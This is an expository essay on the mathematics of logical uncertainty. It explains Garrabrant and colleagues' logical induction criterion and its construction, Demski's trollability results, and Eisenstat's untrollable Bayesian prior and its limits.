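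Each bracket stands for buying one share at today's price. The coefficient $\xi_i$ is the number of shares to buy, and a negative number means a sale. It can be a fixed number or a formula that depends on any prices up to and including today's. The formula may use fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and division by any value of at least 1.

For example, suppose $\varphi$ costs 40 cents and its double negation, "not not $\varphi$", costs 55 cents. A trader can buy shares of the cheaper sentence and sell the same number of shares of the more expensive one, with the number equal to the price difference in dollars, here 0.15. The trader pays 6 cents and receives 8.25 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the shares cancel and the trader keeps 2.25 cents. The trader doesn't need an opinion about whether $\varphi$ is true or what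 it means.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider this the main difference from earlier methods for combining expert advice. Ordinary experts predict the outcomes themselves, whereas a trader receives the combined prices and needs to correct only the errors it can detect. A trader that makes no trades on a given day corresponds to a "sleeping expert", which makes no prediction in that round.

A trader is efficiently computable if some program can write down $T_n$ in a number of steps polynomial in $n$, so the time allowed grows each day, but at a limited rate. This limit applies to writing the formula $T_n$, which can refer to "today's price of $\varphi$" even if computing that price would take far longer.

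### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

Today's trades depend on today's prices, and the market has to set today's prices to account for those trades. To see how this can go wrong, let $\chi$ be the sentence "the price of $\chi$ today is below 50 cents", and suppose a trader buys a share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. This trader profits at every possible price. If the price is 49 cents, for example, $\chi$ is true and the trader gains 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents, $\chi$ is false and the trader gains 50 cents.

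Requiring each $\xi_i$ to be a continuous function of the prices solves this problem. The trader's order then changes gradually with the prices, so the trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling. It might buy one share at 49 cents, half a share at 49.5 and none at 50, then sell gradually more as the price rises further. At 50 cents it doesn't trade, so it makes no profit even though the sentence is false.

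Taylor took the idea from reflective oracles, which MIRI researchers had used to let programs reason about one another without paradox. Continuous traders have access to prices with only finite precision, much as a reasoner under the 2013 reflection principle had only approximate knowledge of its own probabilities.

This restricts the traders very little. A rule such as "sell one share if the price is above 60 cents" can become "sell nothing at 60 cents or below, one share at 61 cents or above, and a proportionate amount in between". The new rule misses part of the profit only when the price is between 60 and 61 cents, and the trader can make that band arbitrarily narrow.

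### When a trader exploits the market

A trader's net worth in a world $W$ is the cash it has received minus the cash it has spent, plus the value of its shares if $W$ is the real world. Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of its negation at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. It spends \$2.47 overall. If the deductive process has already published "1+1=2", the trader's net worth is 53 cents in worlds where the conjecture is true and \$1.53 in worlds where it is false. Before publication, there are also plausible worlds where "1+1=2" is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true. In those worlds the four shares are worthless and the trader owes four dollars on the shares it sold, so its net worth is −\$6.47.

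Now collect the trader's net worth on every day, in every world that is plausible on that day:

$$\{\,W(T_1+\dots+T_n)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ W\text{ plausible on day }n\,\}.$$

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

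For example, suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the most the trader could plausibly have lost by then is the \$4.50 it spent on nine shares. From day 10 on, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end.

A trader can also exploit the market through sentences that the theory never settles. If neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ is provable but "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is, the trader can buy ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for \$5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", the shares are worth at least \$10 in every plausible world, even though the process never publishes either sentence on its own. If the prices don't change, the trader can keep repeating the purchase.

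The upper bound applies to the trader's net worth in the most favorable plausible world, so a trader can exploit the market without being sure of a profit. Suppose an undecidable sentence has a price of 0 every day. A trader that takes a free share each day can't lose anything, and after $n$ days its net worth is $n$ dollars in some plausible world. The original rule against Dutch books allows this price, because the reasoner doesn't lose money in the worlds where the sentence is false. The criterion is therefore stricter than the old rule in one respect, though Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a weakening.

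The criterion is much more lenient about finite losses, because it rules out only profits that grow without limit. Suppose the market charges ten cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if a certain digit is a 7, and a trader has the answers for a thousand such tickets written into its code. If 100 of the digits are 7s, the trader earns \$90 by buying those tickets and another \$90 by selling the other 900. The \$180 profit is finite, so the trader hasn't exploited the market. A time limit alone couldn't exclude this trader, because a fast program can contain any finite list of answers.

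### Two exclusive claims at 70 cents each

Suppose the market prices $\varphi$ and $\psi$ at 70 cents each, and the deductive process has already published that they are not both true. A trader sells one share of each for \$1.40. At most one is true in any plausible world, so the trader owes at most a dollar. It gains 40 cents if one is true and \$1.40 if neither is. If the prices don't change, it can repeat the trade every day without risk.

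The earlier repairs left open the harder case, in which nobody has yet proved that the sentences exclude each other. Consider two slow programs, A and B, that finish on every input and never both print 1 on the same input. Suppose that running both programs on a particular input gives a proof of this in the theory for that input, but the theory has no proof for all inputs at once. Let $\varphi_n$ be "A prints 1 on input $n$" and $\psi_n$ be "B prints 1 on input $n$", both of which are easy to write down. Suppose also that on infinitely many days $n$ the market price of each sentence is 70 cents, long before the deductive process settles either.

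A trader that sells one share of each on such a day receives \$1.40. In some worlds that are still plausible, both sentences are true, so the trader owes \$2 and its net worth is −60 cents. Once the published theorems rule these worlds out, the trader has gained at least 40 cents in every plausible world.

Selling a new pair every day would be too risky. With a thousand pairs unsettled, the trader would be down \$600 in the worst plausible world, and if the proofs take longer and longer to arrive, its possible losses have no limit. It should therefore sell one pair, wait until the theorems settle it, and only then sell another. If each pair yields only the minimum profit, its lowest plausible net worth, in dollars, goes through the values

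$$-0.60,\quad 0.40,\quad -0.20,\quad 0.80,\quad 0.20,\quad 1.20,\ \dots$$

The trader's net worth never falls below −60 cents, and after a hundred settled pairs it has reached \$40. Because the market keeps repeating its mistake, the trader always finds another pair to sell, and its profit grows without limit. A logical inductor can therefore price each sentence of a pair at 70 cents on only finitely many of these days. After the last of them, it avoids the mistake even for pairs whose proofs are still far in the future.

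This argument works even if nobody has a reason to believe in the pattern. The criterion covers every efficient trader, including one whose program assumes that A and B never both print 1. Other traders assume false patterns, but they lose money, so the criterion doesn't require the market's prices to fit those patterns.

This strategy needs two adjustments to count as an efficient, continuous trader. First, checking whether the theorems have settled a pair may take longer than the trader's time limit allows. Garrabrant and colleagues let the trader check the sets $D_1,\dots,D_n$ on day $n$ for at most $n$ steps each, and treat the pair as open until one of the checks finishes. The trader may detect late that a pair is settled, but this only delays the next sale. Second, the trader can't start selling abruptly at a threshold. Instead, it can sell nothing if the two prices add up to \$1.30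 or less, a full share of each if they add up to \$1.40 or more, and a fraction in between. It also reduces each sale so that its unsettled shares never exceed one pair in total.

The profit can grow extremely slowly. Suppose the theorems that settle pair $n$ appear on day $2^n$. A trader that sells pair 1 can sell again on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. By day 65,536, four of its pairs have settled and it has earned at least \$1.60. Its next pair settles on day $2^{65{,}536}$, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The trader still exploits the market, because the definition requires only that the profit have no upper bound.

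### Setting prices against a single trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is an algorithm that computes a logical inductor. Their construction begins with a single trader and a market maker who sees the trader's formula for the day and then sets the prices.

If the formula mentions $k$ sentences, a set of prices for them is a point in a $k$-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. We can adjust the prices by adding to each one the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then cutting off the result at 0 and 1. Adding shares to dollars is odd, as the authors acknowledge, but it has the right effect of raising the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell.

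Because the trader's formula is continuous, so is the adjustment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. At that point the adjustment changes no price. This leaves three possibilities for each sentence:

- The trader doesn't trade in it.
- The trader buys it, and the price is already 1. It pays a dollar for something worth at most a dollar.
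- The trader sells it, and the price is already 0. It receives nothing and may owe something.

So the trader doesn't profit in any world.

The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which the market maker can't write down exactly. But at prices close enough to it, the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world. The market maker can find such prices by testing one list of fractions after another. Each test takes finitely many steps, because only the truth values of the $k$ sentences matter. The daily limits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the trader never gains more than a dollar in total, whatever the deductive process publishes.

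Several traders can take part if the market maker adds their formulas together and treats the sum as one trader. Suppose one trader pushes the price of each of our two exclusive sentences toward 70 cents. If $\varphi$ costs $p$ and $\psi$ costs $q$, it buys $0.7-p$ shares of $\varphi$ and $0.7-q$ of $\psi$. A second trader bets that the sentences are exclusive by selling $p+q-1$ shares of each. Their orders cancel when both sentences cost about 57 cents. The first trader then buys 0.13 shares of each sentence from the second, and the market maker isn't left holding anything.

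When the theorems confirm that the sentences are exclusive, the first trader has paid about 15 cents for shares worth at most 13. If the second trader uses such profits to place orders ten times as large, the price of each sentence moves to about 51 cents, for a total of $1.02. The prices now fit the relation between the sentences more closely, although the algorithm has no rule about exclusive sentences.

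### Limiting losses and including every trader

The sum of all efficient traders might fail to exploit the market even though one of them does, because a reckless trader could lose enough to offset the other's winnings.

The second part of the construction therefore gives each trader a budget of $b$ dollars. Before each trade, the procedure compares the trade's possible loss in each plausible world with the money the trader would have left there. If the loss would be larger in any of these worlds, the procedure shrinks the whole order until the trader can afford it in all of them. For example, suppose a trader with a budget of \$5 has lost \$4 in some plausible world and wants to make a trade that would lose another \$3 there. It has \$1 left in that world, so it may place only a third of the order. If a trader's orders, without shrinking, would have used up the budget in some plausible world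 on an earlier day, the trader has to stop for good.

The possible loss depends on today's prices, which the market maker hasn't set yet, so the procedure writes the reduction into the trader's formula, which remains continuous. A trader that never risks as much as $b$ dollars can trade exactly as before. Every exploiter has a limit on its possible losses, so some whole-dollar budget leaves its trades unchanged.

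No one can tell in advance which budget that is, so the third part includes every trader with every budget. This requires a list of all efficient traders. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, but an algorithm can list every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stop each program when it reaches the polynomial's step limit. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. The list then includes every efficient trader at least once and no inefficient ones.

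The $k$th trader on the list starts on day $k$. Let $B_n^{k,b}$ be its order on day $n$ when it has a budget of $b$ dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues combine all these orders into a "trading firm" with the strategy

$$F_n=\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,B_n^{k,b}.$$

The infinite sum can be computed in finitely many steps. Only the first $n$ traders are active on day $n$. For each trader, budgets larger than anything it could have lost so far don't change its orders, so one can add up those budgets' weights in a single step.

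The weights also limit the firm's losses. A trader with budget $b$ can lose at most $b$ dollars, so the firm can lose at most

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}b\,2^{-k-b}=2$$

dollars. Suppose now that some efficient trader exploits the market. With a large enough budget its gains have no upper bound. The firm receives a fixed fraction of these gains and loses at most \$2 on everything else, so it exploits the market too.

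On each day $n$, the algorithm first has the firm use past prices to write its combined order as a formula. The market maker then finds prices at which this order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Over all days the firm gains no more than a dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

These figures also limit what a single trader can win. If the $k$th trader with budget $b$ has a net worth of $G$ in some plausible world, the firm has at least $2^{-k-b}G-2$ dollars there. The firm's holdings can't exceed \$1, so $G$ is at most $3\cdot2^{k+b}$. The trader that sells exclusive pairs never risks more than 60 cents, so a budget of \$1 is enough. If it were twentieth on the list, it could win at most about \$6.3 million. It makes at least 40 cents on each overpriced pair, so it could settle at most 15.7 million of them. In practice it would come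 much later on the list. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, so in a list ordered by length, a program that long could easily be in a position around $10^{30}$. The bound would then be enormous.

Theorems affect the prices only through the traders' orders, since the market maker never uses theorems itself. Budgets shrink the orders of traders that have bet against published theorems, and some traders run the deductive process themselves and bet on what it publishes. The market therefore learns which patterns hold by letting some traders place larger orders than others. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, admit that this way of updating beliefs isn't very transparent, and leave open whether there is a more principled account of how a single proof should change the probabilities.

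### Why the traders need a time limit

No computable market over a theory like Peano arithmetic could satisfy a stronger criterion that admitted every computable trader, however slow. For each $n$, let $\delta_n$ be the sentence "the price of $\delta_n$ on day $n$ is below 50 cents". A slow trader can run the market's own algorithm to find this price in advance. It then buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise.

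The order is a fixed number by the time the trader submits it, so it doesn't break the continuity rule. The trader gains more than 50 cents if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and at least 50 cents otherwise, because the sentence is then false. Until the deductive process settles the sentence, the trader risks no more than 50 cents. By keeping only one such bet open at a time, the trader makes unlimited profit at limited risk.

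Continuity therefore protects the market only from traders that can't compute its prices beforehand. The same argument shows that a logical inductor over such a theory can't compute all its prices for day $n$ in polynomial time, because an efficient trader, which runs in polynomial time, could then compute them too and use this strategy.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time traders because polynomial time is mathematically convenient, and they note that the same construction works with other classes, such as traders that run in linear time. A market built against linear-time traders would learn fewer patterns but could run faster.

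### What changed in 2016

The criterion differs from the classic rule against Dutch books in what it applies to, the form of its condition, and who may test it. Some of these changes had precedents in the earlier work.

| Requirement | What it judges | Condition | Who or what may test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, on de Finetti's argument | One set of prices | No finite set of bets loses in every case consistent with the axioms | Any bookmaker |
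| Hacking's version (1967) | One person's prices at one time | No set of bets loses in every case possible as far as she knows | Not specified |
| Inductive coherence | An endless sequence of estimates | Estimates obey three clauses in the limit | Any relation that a fast program can list |
| Generalised Benford test | One probability for each sentence | Probabilities approach the frequency of truth in each irreducible pattern | Any pattern that a fast program can recognise |
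| Logical induction criterion | An endless sequence of prices, together with a deductive process | No trader has unlimited plausible gains and limited plausible losses | Any trader that writes its orders in polynomial time |

Demski's work and inductive coherence already evaluated sequences of estimates. The new criterion adds the deductive process, which determines each day what counts as a possible loss. Prices that meet the criterion can be badly wrong on any finite number of days.

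The new criterion allows only fast programs to bet against the prices. This limit also had a precedent, since inductive coherence and the Benford test both referred to fast programs. But they used those programs only to pick out the sentences to which a requirement applied, and specified separately how the estimates for those sentences should behave.

The largest change is that the logical induction criterion requires only that no efficient trader can exploit the market. It doesn't specify what the price of any sentence should be. To show that a logical inductor has some desirable property, one describes an efficient trader that would exploit any market lacking it.

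Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen desiderata but designed the criterion to meet only two: that an algorithm can compute the probabilities, and that no one can run a Dutch book against them in practice. They derive ten of the others by describing suitable traders.

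## 2016 to 2018: an attempt to save Bayesian updating on proofs

When a new proof appears, a logical inductor's traders change their orders and its market maker calculates new prices, without applying Bayes' theorem. While Garrabrant and his colleagues developed this approach, Abram Demski tried a more conservative repair that kept Bayesian updating. In Demski's version, a reasoner starts with one computable assignment of probabilities, her prior, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it each time someone proves a theorem.

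If such a prior were coherent over Peano arithmetic, no algorithm could compute it and new theorems would never change it. Demski therefore required much less, roughly that the prior obey the truth tables. This lets the reasoner learn from proofs, as Garber's physicists did when they treated an implication as evidence.

He wanted to keep Bayes' theorem because he thought a reasoner should respond to a proof in the way she would have endorsed before seeing it. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* developed this argument in early 2016. Suppose she sells a ticket on $a$ for 33 cents today and agrees to refund the money unless someone proves $t$ tomorrow. If she plans to value the ticket at 40 cents after seeing the proof, a bookmaker can buy it today and sell it back to her tomorrow. He gains 7 cents if the proof arrives and loses nothing if it doesn't. Updating by Bayes' theorem prevents this by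 making the two prices equal.

Demski soon found a serious problem with this plan and described it in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. That piece probably dates from May 2016, although some copies are dated 28 January 2018. A follow-up appeared on 20 May 2016, and MIRI (2016) listed the original as new in its June newsletter, but not in its May one. If Garrabrant's recollection is right, the group had already had the market approach for about three months.

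### Halving the odds with true theorems

Demski calls a mathematician trollable if someone who tells her only true theorems can make her as confident or as doubtful about an open question as he likes. He credits the proof of the simplest version mainly to Garrabrant. It makes three assumptions about her probabilities $P$:

1. An algorithm computes them.
2. They obey the truth-table rules.
3. No theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 0.

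Let $a$ be a sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The first step is to show that some theorem $t$ has $P(t\mid a)\le\frac12$.

Suppose instead that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given $a$. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given $a$. An algorithm could then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by checking whether each sentence's probability given $a$ exceeds 1/2. No algorithm can do this, so a suitable $t$ exists. The troll can find it by going through the theorems and calculating $P(t\mid a)$ for each. (This assumes that the algorithm returns exact fractions. If it returns only approximations, the same argument finds theorems only slightly above 1/2, and joining two of them with "and" gives one below it.)

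The troll doesn't tell her $t$. He tells her "if $a$ then $t$", which is also a theorem because $t$ is. She discards the cases in which $a$ is true and $t$ is false, and keeps every case in which $a$ is false. Her new odds on $a$ are

$$\frac{P(a\land t)}{P(\neg a)}=P(t\mid a)\cdot\frac{P(a)}{P(\neg a)}\le\frac12\cdot\frac{P(a)}{P(\neg a)}.$$

Her updated probabilities still satisfy the three assumptions, so the troll can find another theorem and halve the odds again. If she starts at even odds and each lesson exactly halves them, her probability for $a$ falls from 50% to 33%, then 20%, then 11%. After ten lessons the odds are at most 1 to 1,024, a probability below 0.1%.

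The same trick works in reverse. The troll looks for a theorem $u$ with $P(u\mid\neg a)\le\frac12$ and tells her "if not $a$ then $u$". This halves the odds of $\neg a$ and so doubles the odds of $a$. Ten exact doublings bring her back to even odds, and ten more take her to 1,024 to 1. If $a$ is undecidable, no theorem will ever settle it, so he can then push her down to one in a million, up to a million to one, and so on forever. Her probability for $a$ never converges, although everything he tells her is true. (The endless version requires that no lesson reduce $a$ or $\neg a$ to exactly 0. A prior that gives every consistent sentence a positive probability ensures this.)

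A claim's consequences are sometimes a reasonable ground for doubting it. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Demski notes that learning this may lower someone's confidence in the axiom. But the troll's theorem $t$ may have nothing to do with $a$. Demski doesn't mention that $t$ follows from $a$ only because it follows from the axioms anyway.

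A reader of *All Mathematicians are Trollable* wondered whether it would help if a proof of "if $a$ then $t$" were always followed by a proof of "if not $a$ then $t$". The reasoner would then learn $t$ itself, and her belief might swing only within a limited range. This isn't enough, because the troll can replace $t$ with the theorem "if $a$ then $t$". The first statement becomes "if $a$, then if $a$ then $t$", which has the same truth table as "if $a$ then $t$". The second becomes "if not $a$, then if $a$ then $t$", which is a tautology, so she learns nothing from it.

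Demski had originally wanted the reasoner to update on the statement that $t$ is provable, not on $t$ itself, and to trust that whatever is provable is true. He showed that the troll can still make her probabilities swing forever for some sentences, now mainly by manipulating her belief that $a$ can't be refuted.

The troll can manipulate the mathematician's probabilities for many decidable sentences too, so the problem matters even if we don't care what she believes about undecidable ones. The manipulation can last until someone proves or disproves the sentence, which is the period when she needs a sensible probability. The problem can also arise without a hostile person. Demski's main worry was that a mathematician's own search for proofs might happen to produce theorems in a misleading order.

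### Why predicting the lessons doesn't help

Learning something she fully expects can't change her mind, so she might hope to protect herself by learning how the troll chooses his theorems. In the follow-up of 20 May 2016, Demski showed that this fails even against a very simple troll. He stated the result for updates on provability, but the idea is easier to see with updates on the theorems themselves.

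Suppose the troll lists all the theorems $t_1,t_2,\dots$ in a fixed order and teaches her "if $a$ then $t_1$", "if $a$ then $t_2$", and so on. Each lesson multiplies the odds of $a$ by the probability she gives the next theorem, assuming that $a$ and the earlier theorems are true. After $n$ lessons, the odds have changed by a factor of

$$P(t_1\land t_2\land\dots\land t_n\mid a).$$

Good predictions make the individual factors approach 1, but their product can still approach 0, as it does when the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. In that case, by the 99th lesson she gives the next theorem a probability of 99% if $a$ is true, yet the odds of $a$ have fallen to a hundredth of their original value.

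To avoid this, her predictions would have to improve so quickly that the product stays above some positive number. Then, for some $m$, the remaining product after the first $m$ theorems would be above 3/4. Given $a$ and those $m$ theorems, she would give every theorem a probability above 3/4 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/4. An algorithm could again separate the two groups, which is impossible. So for any computable prior, this troll drives the odds of $a$ to 0.

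He doesn't have to look for especially damaging theorems, and she may have far more computing power than he does. She can make him harmless by proving the theorems before he presents them, as long as she doesn't let him influence the order of her search. But then her beliefs depend on the order of her own proofs, which may be just as misleading.

### Updating on what the source asserts

Demski reported a remark, made in a discussion at MIRI, that the reasoner was ignoring where her information came from. Someone who sees only red balls come out of a ball pit should conclude much less about the pit if she knows that a person is picking out the red ones. At the time, Demski had no good way to model this.

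Sam Eisenstat found one, which Demski wrote up in *An Untrollable Mathematician* on 23 January 2018. It uses the random sampling from Demski's earlier prior, in which each sentence has a fixed weight, its chance of being drawn each time. The procedure now discards a sentence only if a truth table shows that it contradicts those already accepted. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the accepted sentences as a model of what the reasoner learns from nature, in order. When she sees the fifth proof, she updates on "the fifth sentence asserted is $t$", not just on "$t$ is true". The probability of $a$ is then the chance that $a$ appears later in the sequence.

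Suppose, as in the earlier example, that $a$ has weight 0.03, $\neg a$ has weight 0.01 and no other sentence yet bears on either, so the probability of $a$ starts at 0.75. The troll now asserts "if $a$ then $t$", where $t$ and $\neg t$ have weight 0.02 each. From now on, drawing $\neg t$ rules out $a$, while drawing $t$ first removes this danger and leaves the odds of $a$ at 3 to 1. The new probability of $a$ is

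$$\frac{0.03+0.02\times0.75}{0.03+0.01+0.02+0.02}\approx0.56.$$

The lesson still lowers the probability of $a$, and further lessons can lower it again. But until the assertions settle $a$, there is at least a 3% chance that $a$ comes next, so its probability can't fall below 3%. In the same way, the weight of $\neg a$ keeps the probability of $a$ from rising above 99%.

This prior satisfies all three assumptions of the trollability theorem, and a troll could manipulate a reasoner who conditioned it only on the truth of each theorem taught. It escapes only the unstated assumption that the reasoner learns nothing from a lesson except that the theorem taught is true. In the original argument, "if $a$ then $t$" is certain to be true if $a$ is false, but at most 50% likely if $a$ is true. In Eisenstat's model, nature can make only one assertion at a time, so no particular lesson is certain to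 come next even if $a$ is false.

An algorithm can compute the probabilities to any precision. In the example, as long as $a$ is unsettled, each draw has at least a 4% chance of settling it, so the chance that it is still unsettled after 113 draws is below 1%. The truth-table checks always finish, and the procedure never has to search for a proof.

### Why the beliefs converge

Under the model, nature eventually settles every sentence. This is wrong for undecidable sentences, which mathematicians never prove or refute, but the mathematician's probabilities still converge.

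To see why, suppose we want later theorems to change the probability of $a$ by no more than about 1%. We choose a finite collection of sentences that includes $a$ and $\neg a$ and has a total weight above 0.99985. The sentences outside the collection have a total weight below 0.00015, while $a$ alone has weight 0.03, so there is about a 0.5% chance that the sampling draws an outside sentence before it settles $a$.

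A finite collection of sentences has only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some date the theorems have excluded every combination they will ever exclude. A troll can keep announcing that $a$ implies various sentences outside the collection, but the sampling will almost certainly settle $a$ before it draws any of them, so the announcements have almost no effect.

The limits depend only on which sentences nature eventually asserts, not on their order. If nature eventually asserts every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limits are coherent over it. Eisenstat's prior shows that a computable reasoner can update by Bayes' theorem and still be protected from trolls. In 2016 Demski had feared that a reasoner would have to choose between the two.

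### Large swings and fixed weights

One reader objected that the protection is useful for only finitely many sentences. The weights add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a weight of 1% or more. If a sentence and its negation both have weights below 1%, the bounds allow the troll to push the sentence's probability from below 1% to above 99%. The reader found it especially unnatural to protect only a few members of an infinite family of very similar sentences, such as the instances of a proof by induction.

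Another reader asked whether the reasoner's beliefs about unsettled sentences were therefore essentially arbitrary. A defender of the prior replied that these beliefs still come from a definite distribution over sequences that obey the truth tables, and that they converge even for unprovable sentences. Convergence rules out endless swings, but it doesn't limit how large the early swings are or how long they last.

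The same defender called the way the prior avoids trolling "a bit cheaty". The prior assumes that nature draws assertions using fixed weights, however strong the evidence against this. If a troll has spent a year announcing only theorems that count against $a$, a reasoner with this prior still expects ordinary random draws from tomorrow on. She also doesn't learn to expect more sentences of a kind that has come up often. This rules out much of the learning that the Benford test was meant to measure. For example, if a tenth of the known digits of pi are 7s, the model gives her no reason to expect the same frequency among later digits.

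Another critic found the prior hard to reconcile with how people judge open problems. For example, many computer scientists doubt that P equals NP (roughly, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) partly because so many ways it could have been true have failed. The critic also objected that the axioms fix all their consequences in advance, whereas the model treats those consequences as being settled one by one.

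### Learning more about the source

On 1 February 2018, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* proposed a version that could learn some patterns. This version adds a pool of randomly drawn programs, each of which accepts or rejects lists of sentences within a time limit. One program might reject any list that breaks the truth tables. Another might reject any list containing both "program $X$ printed $\varphi$" and "not $\varphi$", which amounts to treating whatever $X$ prints as true.

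At each step, the procedure draws a sentence and removes any program that takes too long or rejects both the sentence and its negation. If the remaining programs disagree about which of the two should come next, it picks one at random, in proportion to the total weight of the programs on each side, and removes the programs on the other side. As real theorems are added, rules that fit them remain, while the weight of the programs that disagree with those rules shrinks towards 0. The reasoner could come to trust a slow program before checking most of its output, much as an inductively coherent algorithm does. She could also remain unsure about a complicated tautology, which Garber's calculator and Eisenstat's prior both treat as certain.

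The post gives only informal arguments for many of these properties. The truth-table rule also has a problem. If the program that enforces it can check only some contradictions, it may accept a list of sentences and then find that adding either the next sentence or its negation produces a contradiction. The program then rejects both, and the procedure removes the program. As a result, the prior assigns a probability close to 1 to the truth tables eventually failing, even though they have held so far. The method must also settle every sentence within a predictable time, which makes it hard to represent the belief that neither $\varphi$ nor $\neg\varphi$ will appear for an astronomically long time.

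In March 2020 Demski found a more general obstacle while thinking about filtered evidence, which is evidence that someone has selected before showing it to you. Suppose a listener believes a speaker is honest, so she would be certain of any sentence he asserted. She also thinks he may be following a particular program that lists exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic. If he is, his assertions keep confirming this hypothesis, and its probability may rise above 1/2.

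At that moment, she gives each theorem a probability above 1/2 that he will eventually assert it. She believes what he asserts, so she must already give every theorem a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. Her beliefs would again separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, so no algorithm could compute them. Eisenstat's reasoner avoids the contradiction because she never becomes confident in such a hypothesis.

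A reader replied that the trouble comes from expecting the listener to work out now everything that an endless program will ever print, and has little to do with filtering or honesty. Demski largely agreed, and said the result would be better framed as a limit on attempts to make Eisenstat's prior learn more. He added that Bayesian probability has no way to express that a hypothesis implies something the reasoner hasn't yet worked out. If the hypothesis gives an assertion probability 1, it does so immediately. The listener's beliefs about the speaker therefore bring back the requirement of logical omniscience.

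### Comparison with logical inductors

Logical inductors also converge for any order of proofs, because a trader could profit without limit if their probabilities kept swinging forever. The table below compares them with the two Bayesian methods.

| Method | Response to a new theorem $t$ | Converges for any order of proofs | Patterns learned before proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning a computable prior on theorems | Bayes' theorem, applied to "$t$ is true" | No | None guaranteed |
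| Eisenstat's prior | Bayes' theorem, applied to "the $n$th assertion is $t$" | Yes | Mainly relations that truth tables reveal |
| Logical inductor | New market prices | Yes | Any pattern whose repeated neglect an efficient trader could exploit |

Eisenstat's prior has two advantages over the market. A reader can follow exactly how one proof changes each probability, and its probabilities reach the same limits whatever the order of the proofs, which the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee. Neither method lets us tell how soon its probabilities will settle down, and a logical inductor's probabilities can also swing widely on any finite number of days.

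Logical induction and Eisenstat's prior differ most importantly in what they learn while a question is still open. A trader can eventually exploit a market that keeps misjudging how often remote digits of pi are 7s, whereas Eisenstat's prior can correct such an error only as it learns the digits one at a time. In his illustrated account of the prior, Demski still considered logical induction the best available treatment of logical uncertainty, but he hoped simple sampling methods would gain more of its properties.

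## 2016 to 2026: which difficulties returned in the new setting

The logical induction criterion replaced a long list of requirements with one condition, but a single condition can still be too weak in some respects and too strong in others. The criterion remains in use ten years later. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. Since 2016, researchers have found that it still has several of the old difficulties, some in a milder form.

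### How long to wait

Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed, and the definitions don't determine how long the algorithm takes. The running time depends heavily on the order in which the market maker tries fractions and the order in which the trading firm lists its traders, and the paper specifies neither. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time an algorithm spends on each day's prices and the number of days the prices need to settle, but they don't quantify it.

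"Logical Induction" proves a limit on every logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic. No algorithm can compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of a dollar if the sentence is provable.

The first step of the proof is to show that if the theory doesn't prove $\varphi$, the price of $\varphi$ can't approach a dollar. A trader could buy one share of $\neg\varphi$ when it costs less than 50 cents, another when it costs less than 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than a dollar in total. Some world in which $\neg\varphi$ is true always remains plausible, and each share is worth a dollar in such a world. If the price of $\neg\varphi$ approached 0, the trader would therefore exploit the market.

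If an algorithm could supply the deadlines, we could use it to decide whether $\varphi$ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof. The other tries margins of 10 cents, 1 cent, a tenth of a cent and so on, and looks for a day after the deadline on which the price is still outside the margin. If $\varphi$ is provable, only the first search succeeds, because the price is always within the margin after the deadline. If it isn't, only the second succeeds, because the price stays at least some fixed distance from a dollar and so is outside any smaller margin. But no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems, so none can supply the deadlines.

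Someone who sees a price of 97 cents on day one million therefore has no general way to calculate whether the price has settled. Mercier and colleagues made this complaint about computable approximations, and it applies equally to logical inductors.

The number of days isn't a fixed measure of effort either. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a logical inductor's prices on days $2^{2^n}$ (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on) form a market that even exponential-time traders can't exploit. If such a trader could exploit these prices, a polynomial-time trader could make the same trades on those days and none on other days. It would have enough time, because a polynomial in $2^{2^n}$ eventually exceeds $2^{n^c}$ for any fixed $c$. It would then exploit the original market, which no polynomial-time trader can do.

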